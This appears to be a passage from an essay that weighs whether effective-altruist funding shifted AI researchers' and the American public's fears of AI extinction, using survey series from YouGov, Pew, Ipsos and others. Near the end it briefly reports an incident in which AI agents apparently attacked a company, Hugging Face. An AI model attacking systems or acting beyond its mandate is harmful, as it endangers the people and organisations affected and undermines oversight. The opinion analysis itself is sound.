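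The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something more likely. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the other ten scenarios, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Any effort by donors to make extinction the chief worry of AI researchers has therefore not succeeded.

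Researchers' estimates have also changed much less than the funding. In 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) puts the median at 2% in 2019. It was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although ChatGPT and the extinction statement both came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six, which may explain part of the fall.

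The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Donors had been arguing for this, but AI had also become far more capable, and either could have changed a researcher's mind.

### What the public fears

The most quoted poll of 2026, published during the argument over effective altruism, found that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Public First, a London polling firm unconnected to the American political network of the same name, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could do so, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half of respondents believed that AI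 leaders who warn of such a disaster are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Forlini uses the 63% to suggest that hostility to AI grew after the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. But one poll can't show a rise, and the pollsters interviewed people at about the time the attacks began. The interviews also came just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown, so the figure may partly reflect an unusually alarming week.

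YouGov has asked a similar question for longer. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov 2023). It asked 1,989 adults that November, in the second poll of the series. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the figure for late 2024, from 1,110 adults, and YouGov gives the figures for 2025.

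| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Nearly half of Americans were concerned in the spring of 2023, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, though the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause had appeared the month before. Concern then fell by ten percentage points in twenty months, while donors kept funding warnings. It recovered in 2025, when donors' spending rose sharply.

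People who are concerned about extinction may not expect it or vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Far more people are worried when pollsters ask about more ordinary harms. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, compared with 41% who were concerned that some technology would end the human race. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says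 AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes growing majorities who fear for jobs and education. The education figures are the closest these polls come to measuring worry about cheating.

These results broadly support Matthew Adelstein's remark that most people's fears are not the ones billionaires talk about. The pattern held even after the hacks and resignations of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Donors who worry about loss of control have spent heavily on the second concern, which fewer people chose.

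Polls by campaigners call for more caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes people more likely to agree, because most would say the same of aeroplanes or medicines.

### China and the United States

According to Roytburg, Sacks cited a gap between Chinese and American opinion as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American minds. In China, 83% of respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. Both figures appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from surveys by the polling firm Ipsos.

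A gap at one moment can't isolate the effect of donations. One would at least need to know whether it widened as the money was spent. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, before ChatGPT came out, 78% of Chinese and 35% of American respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Subtracting China's change from America's gives:

(39 − 35) − (83 − 78) = −1 percentage point

Americans had become slightly more favourable to AI, and the gap between the two countries had grown by only one point, which could easily be chance. If donors' campaigns after 2022 had turned Americans against AI, the gap should have grown much more. The calculation can't rule out an effect from earlier spending, although most of that went on research and elite institutions rather than persuading the public. It also assumes that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody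 can check.

Other countries in the Stanford report also fit Sacks's explanation poorly. Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were about as doubtful as the United States, though effective altruists have spent far less on public warnings there. Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) were nearly as favourable as China. People in fast-growing economies may expect more from new technology. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, so the true figure for China may be lower.

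### What the money probably changed

The case that effective altruists influenced professionals is much stronger than the case that they influenced the public. Donors had paid for the training and first jobs of people who were ready to help when ChatGPT made politicians want advice. Without the grants, legislators would probably have had fewer specialists to consult at first, and might have relied more on the AI companies or on AI ethics researchers.

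The money also affected the words people use. "Existential risk" comes from Bostrom, and "alignment" became the standard name for Wiener's problem largely through the circle around Yudkowsky and the researchers whom safety donors later funded. The survey question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" closely resembles Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of their AI agents may well have come to that fear independently, but effective altruists helped spread the vocabulary available to describe it.

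We can only guess how much sooner the field grew because of the donors. Companies and governments took a serious interest once chatbots became popular, so a field of AI safety would almost certainly exist by now even without the donors. It would probably be smaller and less experienced, and it might pay more attention to misuse and less to machines that escape control. If AI is dangerous, a head start of several years could still matter a great deal, because it would have given researchers more time to prepare.

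### Telling the causes apart

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the best long series on American opinion. The share of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026, when the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 people. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, with no visible effect on this measure.

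The jump in 2023 is harder to interpret because ChatGPT spread through schools and offices in the same months that the open letter and the extinction statement came out. Using AI may have made people more worried. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But frequent users may also read more news about AI, including warnings from groups that donors fund.

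Party politics has also had an effect. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Trump's embrace of the AI industry might explain this split. A general campaign of fear would not explain it unless it persuaded only liberals.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
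|---|---|---|
| Donors' campaigns | Fear of extinction rose in 2025 as grants grew | It had fallen in 2023–24 despite continued spending; Pew's measure stayed flat |
| New AI products | Pew's measure jumped as ChatGPT spread; frequent users were more afraid | Products went on improving after 2023 without a further jump |
| Party politics | Liberals became more afraid and conservatives did not | 60% of Trump voters also saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll |
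| The events of 2026 | Polls in September found widespread fear for human survival | The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September |

Our World in Data points out that comparable, long-run polling on AI is rare. Pollsters could provide better evidence by repeating the same questions every month. Researchers could then compare the answers with the dates of product releases and donor-funded advertising. Grant dates alone would not be enough, because a group may spend a grant a year or more after receiving it.

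A campaign group such as ControlAI could run the most convincing test by choosing at random which cities see its advertisements, then polling people in those cities and elsewhere. Surveys at public talks are much less useful because they can't show how a talk would affect people who would never choose to attend. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50% before anyone spoke.

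Accidents offer another test, since donors do not choose when they happen. If a pollster is already interviewing people when news breaks that AI agents have attacked a company, comparing answers from before and after should show how much the attack changed opinion. Even then, donors might be responsible for some of the change. The public would have heard about the attack on Hugging Face without effective altruism, but investigators from two groups with ties to the movement supplied some of the more alarming details.
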